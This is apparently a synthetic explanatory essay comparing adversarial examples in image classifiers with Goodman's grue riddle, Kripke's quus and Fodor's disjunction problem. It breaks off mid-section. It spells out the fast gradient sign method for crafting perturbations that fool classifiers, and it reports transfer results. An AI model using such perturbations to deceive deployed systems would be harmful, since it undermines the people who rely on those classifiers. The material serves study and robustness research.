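# Adversarial examples and Goodman's new riddle of induction

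## Goodman's riddle and adversarial examples: the basic notions

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that a trained classifier gives it a different label. For example, a slightly altered photograph of a panda is labelled "gibbon". Machine learning researchers named such inputs in 2013. The new riddle of induction, which the American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave its best-known form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954), concerns the step from observed cases to unobserved ones. The same observations fit both ordinary concepts such as "green" and contrived ones such as "grue", which agree on everything observed so far but differ afterwards.

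Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argued that adversarial examples give philosophers a reason to reopen Goodman's riddle. The comparison raises the question of whether the classifier in the panda example has learned a consistent concept that differs from the human one, roughly as grue differs from green, or has only made a mistake. The answer depends largely on the exact definitions, and both Goodman's riddle and adversarial examples are easy to misstate.

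### Hume's problem and Goodman's

Induction is reasoning from examined cases to unexamined ones. David Hume argued in 1739 that nothing could justify it. Arguing from its past success does not help, since that argument is itself an induction.

Goodman thought the demand was impossible to meet and also unnecessary, because deduction is in the same position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman*, he held that people justify a deductive inference by showing that it follows valid rules, and they accept the rules because the rules more or less match the inferences they already accept. They revise both the rules and their judgments about inferences until the two agree. On this view, induction can have no better justification, and the remaining task is to state its rules.

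Instances confirm some generalisations but not others. A piece of copper that conducts electricity supports "all copper conducts electricity", but a man in this room who is a third son does not support "all men in this room are third sons", although the two cases have the same form. Goodman called generalisations like the one about copper lawlike. Their instances confirm them, and they also support claims about cases that never arose, such as "if this spoon were copper, it would conduct". Goodman's emerald example shows how hard it is to say what makes a generalisation lawlike.

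### The definition of grue

Suppose that every emerald anyone has examined before some time t was green. Goodman introduced a new predicate:

> A thing is grue if and only if it is examined before time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue.

All the emeralds on record are green and were examined before t, so they are all grue as well. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) presents the argument with a thousand emeralds, where each report that a stone is green comes with an equally true report that it is grue. If instances always confirm a generalization, the stones support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" to the same degree. But for an emerald first examined after t, the first hypothesis predicts that it will be green, while the second predicts that it will be grue, which for a stone not examined before t means blue.

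The riddle also works with properties other than blue. Goodman defined "grund" as true of green things examined up to t and of round things not examined by then. The thousand stones are also instances of "all emeralds are grund", which predicts that the remaining emeralds are round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* draws the general lesson that anyone free to pick concepts at will could confirm virtually anything.

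Hume asked why the unobserved should resemble the observed at all. Goodman's riddle remains even if we grant that it will, because grue emeralds followed by more grue emeralds are also a case of the unobserved resembling the observed. Speaks remarks that assuming nature to be uniform seems only to make matters worse.

Many accounts of the riddle paraphrase the definition loosely. Buckner's version is "green before time t or blue after time t", which easily suggests a stone that turns from green to blue at t. Goodman's definition involves no such change. It depends on when someone examines the thing, not on when the thing has its colour. A green emerald examined before t is grue, and it can stay both green and grue forever. An emerald not examined before t is grue only if it is blue, and it may have been blue all along. *Goodman's original definition of grue*, a web page that collects his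 wordings verbatim, describes a world of grue emeralds as one in which people happen to find all the green ones first. Goodman confirmed in *Problems and Projects* (1972) that his definition "does not require that a thing change from green to blue".

He also thought that basically the same riddle arises if "grue" applies to momentary stages of things, so for many purposes the slip does little harm. It does matter for classifiers. One can object to the colour-change reading that stones do not change colour without a cause, but this objection does not apply to the original version, which separates things that were in the evidence from things that were not.

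### Why the mention of a time does not settle it

The first complaint most people make is that "grue" has a date in it and "green" does not. Rudolf Carnap, a leading logician of induction, proposed something of this kind in 1947: the predicates fit for induction are the purely qualitative ones, whose definitions refer to no particular time or place. Goodman's answer uses a second invented predicate. A thing is bleen if it is examined before t and is blue, or is not so examined and is green. The two vocabularies then line up like this:

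| | Green thing | Blue thing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examined before t | grue | bleen |
| Not examined before t | bleen | grue |

People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to define "green" as "examined before t and grue, or not so examined and bleen". A green emerald still in the ground is unexamined and bleen, so it satisfies this definition. They would define "blue" the same way, with "grue" and "bleen" swapped. For these speakers, it is the definition of "green" that mentions a date. The date therefore distinguishes grue from green only for someone who already takes green and blue as basic, and that choice is what needed to be defended.

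Referring to a particular time is not much of a defect in a concept in any case. The *Projectibility* entry gives the example of "occurring within 30 milliseconds of the big bang", which refers to a particular time and is useful in cosmology.

The symmetry argument rules out any test that looks only at grammar or at the form of definitions, but it does not show that green and grue are alike in every respect. Speaks mentions one difference: whether a thing is grue, unlike whether it is green, depends on whether anyone has observed it.

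### Projection and projectibility

Projection is Goodman's term for extending a predicate from examined cases to unexamined ones. A predicate is projectible if its observed instances support the generalisation to new cases. "Green" is projectible and "grue" is not, but these labels don't explain the difference. Goodman's own explanation is based on entrenchment, which is how often people have projected a predicate in the past.

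Projectibility is a matter of what the evidence supports, and it is easy to confuse with truth. Suppose that after t every newly found emerald turns out to be blue, down to the last one. Then "all emeralds are grue" was true and "all emeralds are green" was false. Someone who had predicted green before t would still have reasoned well, and someone who had predicted grue would have reasoned badly and been lucky. Goodman (1984) was explicit on both counts: a valid inductive argument can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, and the wrong categories make an induction invalid "no matter how true the conclusion". (Once the first blue emerald appears, of course, nobody may go on projecting "all emeralds are green", since Goodman required that a projectible hypothesis have no known counterexample.)

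### Classifiers and the definition of an adversarial example

The *Projectibility* entry compares the riddle to fitting a curve. No matter how many points a scientist plots, many curves pass through all of them but differ elsewhere. An image classifier is also a fitted curve, in a space with far more dimensions.

A digital picture is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel (or three for a pixel in colour), usually scaled to between 0 and 1. A classifier is a function f that takes such a list and returns one of a fixed set of labels. When the classifier is a neural network, f has many adjustable parameters, written θ. Engineers choose a loss, J(θ, x, y), which is high when the network gives a low probability to y, the correct label of picture x. Training adjusts θ in small steps to reduce the loss on a finite set of labelled pictures. The engineers then test the network on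 fresh natural data, meaning pictures from the same source that were not used in training.

By that test the early networks did well. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel pictures of handwritten digits. It made no errors on its training pictures and got 1.54% of the test pictures wrong. They then looked at pictures very close to correctly classified ones, which everyone assumed would get the same label. For every picture and every network they tried, they found a nearby picture that looked the same to a person but got the wrong label. They called these pictures adversarial examples.

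In the notation that later became usual, let x be a picture that f labels correctly, and let δ be the perturbation, the small change that someone adds to it. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The second condition limits the largest change to any single number in the list, so no pixel value moves by more than ε. The formula leaves out a third condition, that people must still give x + δ the label they gave x. The limit ε is a proxy for this condition, and choosing it requires some judgement. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a sensible classifier should ignore any change smaller than the precision of the sensor or the file, which for ordinary 8-bit images is 1/255 of the range. For the digits they allowed changes as large as 0.25, reasoning that each pixel there is roughly "ink" or "no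 ink" and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier set no fixed limit, instead picking a wrong label and searching for the smallest perturbation, measured over the whole picture, that would produce it. In one set of their published examples, the classifier labels every altered photograph "ostrich".

### How the search works

Random changes are a poor way to find adversarial examples. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to images of digits until a person could hardly read them, the classifier still labeled about half of them correctly. The perturbations they found by searching were roughly a sixteenth as large and reduced accuracy to zero.

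The search for an adversarial example uses the same methods as training, but it keeps the parameters fixed and changes the picture to raise the loss, whereas training changes the parameters to lower the loss on fixed pictures. The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which works as follows.

1. Run the picture through the network and compute the loss for the correct label.
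2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. For each pixel this is a number whose sign shows whether brightening the pixel slightly would raise the loss or lower it.
3. Throw away the sizes and keep the signs.
4. Move every pixel by ε in the direction of its sign, all at once.

The formula is x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)). To aim for a particular wrong label t, one computes the loss for t instead of y and subtracts the ε term, which lowers that loss. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes this as a single step of gradient descent towards t. The method gives up some precision for speed. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that it does not look for the smallest perturbation, and describes a refinement that takes several smaller steps, keeps the result within the limit ε, and gets better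 results.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes can matter with a simple case, a linear classifier that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n pixels and the weights have average size m, then moving each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by εmn. The shift therefore grows with n, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. For a digit with 784 pixels, weights all of size m, and ε = 0.25, the shift is 196m. If each pixel moved in a random direction instead, most of the contributions would cancel, and the typical shift would be 0.25 × √784 × m, or 7m. Deep networks are not linear functions, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same method to work. On one deep network for digits, it produced an error rate of 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in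 its wrong answers was 97.6%.

Their panda has become the standard illustration. The network was GoogLeNet, which Google researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It labelled the original picture "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues computed the gradient signs, multiplied them by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and added them to the picture. The new picture still looks like a panda to any human viewer, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. This form of the method only pushes a picture away from its correct label, so the researchers had not chosen "gibbon" as a target.

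These networks are now obsolete, but newer ones have the same weakness. NIST, the US standards agency, lists evasion (altering an input so that a working model gets it wrong) among the most widely studied and effective attacks on machine learning. Theorists are still studying the weakness, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

### Transfer

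The search for a perturbation uses the parameters of one particular network. Training starts from random values, so a second network ends up with different parameters even on the same data. Szegedy and colleagues thought it natural to expect the exact perturbation to be an accident of one training run. They tested this by splitting the 60,000 MNIST training pictures into two halves. Networks A and B learned from the first half, but B had layers of different sizes. Network C had the same layout as A but learned from the second half. The researchers then gave B and C test pictures perturbed to fool A. All three networks got about 2% of the unaltered test pictures wrong.

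| Change to the test pictures | Errors by B | Errors by C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest perturbations that fool A (about 0.06) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise of about that size | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| The same perturbations enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Researchers call it transfer when a perturbation made for one network also fools a separately trained one. The top row is fairly weak evidence of transfer to C, which made few extra errors. The third row is much stronger evidence, because a modestly larger perturbation in the same direction fooled C on 43% of the pictures, while noise of equal size had almost no effect.

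The result did not fit the explanations of the time, which attributed adversarial examples to overfitting or to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Those would be quirks of an individual network, which other networks have no obvious reason to share. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples might be like the rational numbers among the reals, present near every point but almost never met by chance. Goodfellow and colleagues found instead that they fill broad, continuous regions, so almost any large enough perturbation in the right direction produces one. They also tried to average out the quirks by combining twelve networks trained from different random starts, but this helped little. Perturbations made to fool just one of the twelve still gave the combination an error rate of 87.9%.

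The networks also tended to give the same wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits to fool a deep network and tested them on a much simpler linear classifier. When both got a digit wrong, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Each digit has nine possible wrong labels, so errors spread evenly at random would have matched about 11% of the time. A third model, built to respond only to inputs near stored points, matched the deep network only 54.3% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that the networks had all learned something close to the same linear rule, though they granted that this did not explain every shared mistake. They also thought that classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels. If so, networks trained on different pictures were missing those concepts in much the same way.

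## How the analogy is drawn

To compare a classifier with someone who projects "grue", one has to decide which part of the classifier corresponds to which part of Goodman's story. Most of the matching is straightforward:

| Goodman's riddle | Image classification |
| --- | --- |
| Emeralds examined before t, all of them green | Training pictures with their labels |
| A predicate, such as "green" or "grue" | The set of pictures to which the learned function gives a label |
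| Emeralds not examined before t | Perturbed pictures |
| Projection: the prediction that a new emerald is grue | The label that the network gives to a new picture |

A network's learned function sorts every possible picture by label, though the network has no predicates in the ordinary sense. The pictures it labels "bird" are the extension of "bird" for that network, just as the green things are the extension of "green". If this set agrees with the human one on the evidence but differs elsewhere, the network has a deviant extension. The forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes the worry that engineers think they have taught a machine to recognise birds when it has actually learned a "squiggly alien set" that includes many obvious non-birds and leaves out many obvious birds.

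"Bird" and "panda" name kinds of thing, so some of Goodman's less famous inventions are closer parallels than "grue", which describes colour. *Goodman's original definition of grue* includes one of these, "emeruby", which applies to emeralds examined for colour before t and to rubies not examined before t. GoogLeNet's label "gibbon" similarly covers ordinary gibbons and at least one slightly altered panda.

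Nothing in a classifier corresponds to the date t, but the riddle doesn't depend on dates. Kowalenko (2011) argued in *Reply to Israel on the New Riddle of Induction* that Goodman explicitly posed the much more general problem of projecting any characteristic from any realm of objects to another. Projecting from past to future is one instance, and projecting from natural pictures to perturbed ones can be another.

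The boundary is harder to place. Goodman draws one line, between examined and unexamined emeralds. A classifier is given training pictures, then new natural pictures, and then perhaps perturbed ones, so the line could go in either of two places. The digit classifiers of Szegedy and colleagues labelled about 98% of new natural pictures correctly, so their labels did not become unreliable as soon as training ended. If "after t" corresponds to anything here, it corresponds to the perturbed pictures, and the new natural pictures belong on the same side as the training set even though the network was not trained on them.

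### Counting the rules that fit

Many classifiers can fit the same training labels, as a small example shows. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible pictures of four pixels, each either black or white. If a classifier labels each picture "yes" or "no", there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible classifiers. If the training set supplies labels for ten of the pictures, a classifier that fits must agree with those ten labels, but it can give either label to each of the other six. So 2⁶ = 64 classifiers fit the evidence perfectly.

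Only one of the 64 classifiers that fit the labels is the intended one. Six others differ from it on a single picture, and one gets all six unlabelled pictures wrong. On each unlabelled picture, 32 classifiers output "yes" and 32 output "no", so a vote among them always ties. An eleventh label would cut the 64 to 32, but these would still split evenly on each of the five remaining pictures.

In the four-pixel case, someone could end the uncertainty by labelling all sixteen pictures. There are too many possible real images to do the same. Even if every pixel of an MNIST digit were purely black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) possible pictures, and the training set has labels for only 60,000.

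For some tasks, no finite amount of data is enough. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) proves this for learners whose answers depend on a quantity that keeps taking new values as inputs get longer, such as a position, a count or a date. However large the training set, there is another learner that behaves identically on all the training inputs but answers differently on some longer input. The paper presents this as an exact form of Goodman's riddle, since "grue" depends on the date. The theorem also shows that finite experience does fix the behaviour of a learner that has a finite memory vocabulary and uses only such facts as whether two symbols match. The negative result doesn't strictly apply to picture classifiers, because there are finitely many pictures of a fixed size, but 10²³⁶ pictures are infinitely many for practical purposes.

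The 64 classifiers include absurd ones, and training does not choose among them at random. But all 64 fit the ten labels equally well, so the labels cannot determine which one a learner settles on.

Learning theory has partly explained since the 1980s why classifiers do so well on new pictures, and *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) starts from that explanation. If the class of candidate functions is limited enough and there are enough examples, then any candidate that fits the examples will very probably be right on nearly all new examples from the same source. (Modern networks can represent too many functions for these theorems to fully explain their success.) The guarantee covers only what the source tends to produce. Suppose the source of the four-pixel pictures only ever produces the ten labelled ones. Then all 64 classifiers will always score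 perfectly on pictures from that source, and they will disagree only about pictures that somebody makes on purpose, for instance by flipping a pixel.

### The corner pixel

Aaronson and colleagues give an example with a more realistic task. A network learns to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photograph. Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 if that pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. The engineers want the network to learn x. Another rule is x ⊕ y, where ⊕ is exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

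| Photograph | Label under x | Label under x ⊕ y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cat, red corner | cat | cat |
| Dog, red corner | dog | dog |
| Cat, yellow corner | cat | dog |
| Dog, yellow corner | dog | cat |

The two rules agree on every training photograph, since y is 0 throughout training, but disagree on every photograph with a yellow corner. Aaronson and colleagues say that a neural network could represent either rule about equally easily, and call the example a modern version of Goodman's riddle. As in Goodman's original definition, nothing changes colour, because the photographs with yellow corners are new ones.

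One could object that x ⊕ y is a more complicated rule than x. Aaronson and colleagues answer this as Goodman answered Carnap. If the learner's hypothesis space is set up so that x ⊕ y is a basic rule, then x has the longer description. They conclude that success on data from outside the training source depends on which hypotheses a learner favours by default, and they defend a preference for rules that use few features.

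They also say that nobody seriously expects a working network to confuse cats with dogs because of one yellow pixel. The example shows that the training photographs are consistent with such a rule, but it isn't evidence that networks learn one.

The yellow corner is also not an adversarial example by the usual definition, because turning a red pixel yellow moves its green value from 0 to 1, the largest possible change and far beyond the usual limits. A variant that does meet the definition uses a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, too weak for people to notice and absent from all natural photographs. If y is 1 when the pattern is present and 0 otherwise, the rule x ⊕ y gives the right label to every natural photograph, old or new, but adding the pattern to a photograph swaps its label. No test on natural photographs could distinguish this rule from the intended one.

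### Buckner's argument

Goodman's riddle was discussed in machine learning before anyone applied it to adversarial examples. Deng and Varzi (2019), in *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness*, used it to question how algorithms learn from biased records. If a company has discriminated against women for twenty years, its hiring data fit the hypothesis that women perform worse, and an algorithm that selects the simplest explanation may well adopt that hypothesis.

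Buckner brought the riddle into the debate about adversarial examples, and his argument builds on the experiments of Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, which they scale so that its average over natural data is zero. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

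E[y · f(x)] > 0,

which means that its value correlates with the correct label on natural data. A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive even when someone applies the most damaging permitted perturbation to each picture. It is non-robust if small perturbations can destroy or reverse the correlation.

Buckner does not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows.

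1. Adversarial perturbations work by changing non-robust features.
2. Non-robust features predict the correct labels of natural pictures outside the training set, so a network that responds to them is doing more than overfitting.
3. People do not respond to these features, because a perturbation counts as adversarial only if it leaves human verdicts alone.
4. Goodman found no difference of form between good and bad predicates. He was left with entrenchment, which might reflect an accident of history.
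5. The philosopher W. V. Quine answered in 1969 that evolution has shaped which similarities people notice, so those similarities deserve some trust. This is a reason to rely on the features that people notice, and it gives no reason to reject the others.
6. Therefore non-robust features may be projectible, and human disagreement with the network does not settle the matter.

The first premise holds for only some adversarial examples. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fool one network but contain nothing that helps another network classify natural pictures. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

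The evidence for the second premise comes mainly from one experiment. Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They perturbed each training photograph so that a standard network put it in a different class, chosen by a fixed rule, and then relabelled it with that class. Every new label looks wrong to a person, but a new network trained on these photographs got 43.7% of the ordinary test photographs right, compared with about 10% for guessing. In his preprint, Buckner called it an "unavoidable conclusion" that such features are more than overfitted noise. He was more guarded in the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* later in 2020, where he reported objections from several commentators.

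The third premise is not quite justified, because the definition of a non-robust feature mentions only perturbations. It is a further claim that people cannot perceive or use the feature. Buckner himself cites experiments in which people shown adversarial pictures guessed the networks' labels at rates well above chance.

The step from Quine to the conclusion seems sound, partly because the conclusion is modest. Buckner says only that being foreign to us is not enough to rule these features out. He does not say they are good features, and he argues at length that some may be artefacts, patterns that a network's processing helps to create.

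### Two different analogies

The non-robust features in Buckner's argument differ from grue in one important respect, because they still predict the right labels for natural pictures that the network has never seen, whereas "grue" is false of every emerald first examined after t if emeralds stay green. Buckner takes the features seriously because of this predictive success. His comparison with Goodman therefore conflates two analogies that have different consequences.

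In what can be called the grue analogy, the network's rule fits the evidence but fails on new cases. The rule "cat XOR faint pattern" is a pure case. In the foreign-predicate analogy, the network uses a predicate that people lack but that keeps working on new cases. Buckner's example is colour vision. Many animals have four kinds of colour-detecting cell in their eyes, where most people have three, and can see contrasts in bird plumage that looks uniformly dull to us. Their colour categories are foreign to us but still work on new birds.

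For the grue analogy to hold, the network's labels must agree with ours on natural data, or nearly so (grue fits its evidence perfectly, while real networks make some errors). The labels must also differ from ours systematically on perturbed pictures, since unrelated errors would hardly amount to a predicate. The human label must be the correct one for the perturbed picture, because otherwise the network has made no mistake. The analogy does not depend on whether the perturbation carries any information about natural pictures. The faint pattern carries none, since no natural photograph contains it.

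The foreign-predicate analogy requires the feature to predict labels on natural pictures that were not used in training, and not merely because it correlates with a feature that people already use. The network need not be right about the altered panda. Smoke is a good sign of fire even though a smoke machine can produce it without one. Similarly, a feature might be a reliable sign of gibbons in natural photographs but misleading in a doctored one.

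The formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature covers features that predict well only because they are built from robust ones. Nakkiran pointed out that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all natural data. "Cat XOR faint pattern" is one such counterpart of "cat". It is useful because it matches the correct label on every natural photograph, and non-robust because adding the pattern reverses it, but all of its success comes from ordinary cat recognition. Nakkiran considers the definition vacuous because it implies that every source of data has non-robust features.

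Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, found a similar problem with features that are simple weighted sums of pixel values. He constructed useful, non-robust features in two ways:

- An ensemble adds up many fragile features that are nearly useless one at a time. If they are sufficiently uncorrelated, the sum predicts the label well and is still fragile. (Buckner describes the result as robust, but Goh's ensembles are non-robust.)
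- A containment mixes one robust, useful feature with one fragile, useless feature. The mixture correlates with the label because of the useful part, and a small perturbation can upset it through the useless part.

Buckner calls containments gerrymandered in the same way as "grue" and recommends replacing each one with the more reliable feature it contains. An ensemble is a much better candidate for a foreign predicate, because no single robust feature accounts for its success.

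Goh noted that both kinds satisfy Ilyas and colleagues' definition but that their CIFAR-10 experiment distinguishes them. Ilyas and colleagues explain why in their reply. If the original network had relied on containments, the perturbations would have changed only the useless part of each mixture. The useful part would still have indicated the photograph's original class, so a new network trained on the mislabeled photographs would have learned to associate that part with the wrong class and failed on ordinary test photographs. The 43.7% accuracy is therefore evidence for the foreign-predicate analogy, at least for some of the features that the network used.

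Both analogies can be true of the same network. The grue analogy concerns the network's whole rule and how it treats perturbed pictures, while the foreign-predicate analogy concerns particular features and how well they predict the labels of natural pictures. In the grue analogy, t falls between natural and perturbed pictures, whereas in the foreign-predicate analogy it falls most naturally at the end of training. On that second reading, a feature that still predicts the labels of new pictures has already continued to work after t.

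### Overfitting and changes of source

An overfitted rule matches accidents of the training sample that do not recur, such as mislabelled pictures. Engineers detect overfitting by testing whether the network's accuracy drops on new pictures from the same source. "Cat XOR faint pattern" passes that test with a perfect score, and a useful feature passes by definition, so neither analogy describes overfitting.

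Overfitting can still produce adversarial examples. Nakkiran showed this with pictures that were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little noise in the pixels and a random 10% of them mislabelled. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear rule tolerates perturbations of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a standard image network on 10,000 of these pictures until it matched 99.9% of the training labels, which it could only have done by memorising the wrong ones. Perturbations of 0.01 then changed its classification of almost every test picture. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. He suggests that fitting the mislabelled pictures forces the network's output to change very steeply over short distances. This explanation does not require the network to have a foreign concept of black or white, and the distribution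 the pictures were drawn from contains no fragile feature for it to learn.

A change of source is a different case, in which all the inputs are natural but come from somewhere new. Aaronson and colleagues fitted a standard statistical model to California census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Using nearly all of the 711 available columns, the model had an accuracy (averaged over the two classes) of 87.6% on Californians left out of the fitting and 77.3% on Texans. Overfitting to the Californians in the sample cannot explain the gap, because the model did almost as well on the Californians left out as on those used to fit it. Nobody had searched for Texans the model would misclassify, whereas an adversarial perturbation comes from a search that uses the network itself.

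A change of source can nonetheless expose a grue-like rule without any adversary, as a new camera that turned the corner pixel yellow would expose the rule x ⊕ y. A change of source can also stop a foreign predicate from working. If most of the gibbon photographs in a collection came from one zoo, whose camera left a faint trace that people cannot see, the trace would predict "gibbon" on new photographs from that collection but would be useless elsewhere. Success on new pictures from a single source, which the CIFAR-10 experiment measured, is therefore weaker evidence that a network has found a real property of gibbons than success across several sources.

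## Different concept or mistake: what separates the two

GoogLeNet labels the altered panda "gibbon" every time it receives that picture, and it gives the same label to ordinary gibbons. This consistency is not enough to show that the network has its own concept, covering gibbons and certain altered pandas, and applies it without error. Classifiers of this kind are deterministic, meaning that the same picture always produces the same label. Each label therefore has a set of pictures that receive it, and the network cannot be inconsistent about that set because its own outputs define it.

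This triviality objection applies to any function. Each of the 65,536 possible classifiers for four-pixel pictures has an extension for "yes", including one chosen by tossing a coin sixteen times. So does an untrained network with random parameters. Finding that a network has a deviant extension therefore shows only that the network and people classify some inputs differently, which the first adversarial example already showed.

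The word "mistake" is nearly as easy to justify. A mistake requires a standard, and here the standard is how people use the word "gibbon". Engineers attached that label to one of the network's outputs, and it means gibbon by convention, as "%" means percent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls this derived meaning. The network is wrong about the altered panda by the standard of people's usage, however consistent it is.

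Buckner doubts that there is usually a fact about what an adversarial picture "really" depicts, because such pictures are usually artificial. But there does seem to be a fact about the photograph of a panda that was altered so that a network labeled it a gibbon. The philosopher Dennis Stampe asked in 1977 what makes a photograph a picture of Judy when her identical twin Trudy looks just the same. Resemblance cannot decide it, so what makes it a picture of Judy must be that she played the right part in producing it. A panda played that part in the altered picture, and no gibbon did. Buckner's doubt has more force for patterns generated from scratch.

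So the network has a consistent extension and also makes a mistake by human standards. It is harder to say whether anything about the network itself, apart from the labels people gave it, makes "gibbon" the right or wrong output for that picture.

### Nakkiran's paired features

Nakkiran's remark that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart is a version of the triviality objection. The rule "cat XOR faint pattern" was one such counterpart, and a general recipe is easy to give, though he did not spell one out. Take a robust feature f and define a partner:

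f′(x) = f(x) if x is a natural picture, and −f(x) if it is not.

The two agree on every natural picture, so f′ correlates with the correct label exactly as well as f does and counts as useful. If someone perturbs each picture just enough that it is no longer natural, f still points to the correct label on average, because f is robust. But f′ has the opposite sign on these pictures, so it points to the wrong label on average and is non-robust. The construction requires only that every natural picture has an unnatural one within the permitted limit, which seems a safe assumption for photographs.

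The definition of f′ has the same form as that of grue, with "natural" in place of "examined before t" and a change of sign in place of the switch from green to blue. Goodman's reply to Carnap also applies here. Someone who starts with f′ can define f as "f′ on natural pictures and −f′ on the rest", so the form of the definitions doesn't make either feature more basic.

The recipe works for any robust feature, so we learn nothing about photographs by finding that they have non-robust features. This was Nakkiran's complaint about the formal definition. He wanted an "intrinsic" definition that depends only on the geometry of the data, not on the training sample or the family of classifiers, but he said he knew of no satisfactory one. Goodman's riddle gives some reason to expect that difficulty. The data fit f and f′ equally well, so whatever favours f has to come from somewhere else, such as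 the kind of functions a learner tends to find.

The remark is about which features exist, and it implies that the existence of a deviant feature can't count as evidence of a different concept. It doesn't affect the separate claim that Ilyas and colleagues made about the features trained networks use, since a network may never use a feature close to f′.

### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a similar problem about meaning in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that a person has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another function, quus:

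x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

All her past sums fit quus as well as they fit plus. The sceptic asks why she shouldn't answer 5 if she means to go on using the word "plus" as before.

Goodman asked which prediction the evidence supports. Kripke's sceptic grants the speaker perfect knowledge of everything she has done and thought, and asks what fact makes it true that she meant plus. For a classifier, we can ask what makes it true that GoogLeNet's "gibbon" stands for gibbons rather than for both gibbons and altered pandas. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) ask this about language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, with the training data in place of the speaker's past sums.

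The natural reply is that she meant plus because she was disposed to answer 125 even before anyone asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the main difficulties with this reply. One is that some numbers are too large for anyone to take in, so a person's dispositions don't settle whether she means plus or a function that differs from plus only on those numbers.

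An image classifier doesn't have this difficulty, because its dispositions are complete, unlike any person's. There are finitely many pictures of a given size, and the network would give each one a definite label.

The other difficulty is error, and it applies equally to the network. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, so he answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that he means addition and makes a mistake. But if his dispositions determine what he means, then he means a function that leaves out carrying, and 28 is the correct value of that function. Dispositions include dispositions to make mistakes, so they cannot by themselves determine what someone means.

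By the same reasoning, "gibbon" would be GoogLeNet's correct answer for the altered panda. The answers that Szegedy and colleagues' network gave for the digits it misread in its ordinary test would also be correct, as would every output of every classifier ever built. To say that a network ever errs, we have to disregard some of its dispositions, and we cannot tell which ones from the dispositions alone.

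Jared Warren proposed in 2020 to count only stable dispositions in normal situations, where the speaker is clear-headed and nothing interferes. For a classifier, the normal situations would presumably be natural pictures, and the perturbation would count as interference. The objection is that a person's sums in normal situations are consistent with her meaning plus and answering correctly, but also with her meaning some quus-like function and answering incorrectly. To exclude every quus-like function, the description of normal situations would have to include that she means plus, which is what the proposal was supposed to explain. Nakkiran's pairs show the same problem for classifiers, since f and f′ fit the network's behaviour equally well if only natural pictures count.

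Kripke's solution, which he offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, goes beyond the individual to a community whose members correct one another. Barman and colleagues observe that this works less well for a model, because a model under test is checked only against a benchmark, a fixed record of past judgements, whereas a speaker can still be corrected by other speakers. They add that a community's practice settles which answer is correct but doesn't explain what ability produces it. For example, human practice makes "gibbon" the wrong label for the panda but doesn't show what the network was tracking when it gave that label.

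### Horses, and cows on dark nights

Philosophers of mind call the same difficulty the disjunction problem, and Jerry Fodor gave its best-known form in the 1980s. Suppose thoughts are about whatever causes them. Horses cause a certain symbol in someone's head, so the symbol means "horse". On a dark night, a cow causes it too. Intuitively, the person has mistaken the cow for a horse. But if causes fix meaning, the symbol seems to mean "horse or cow on a dark night", and the person has made no mistake.

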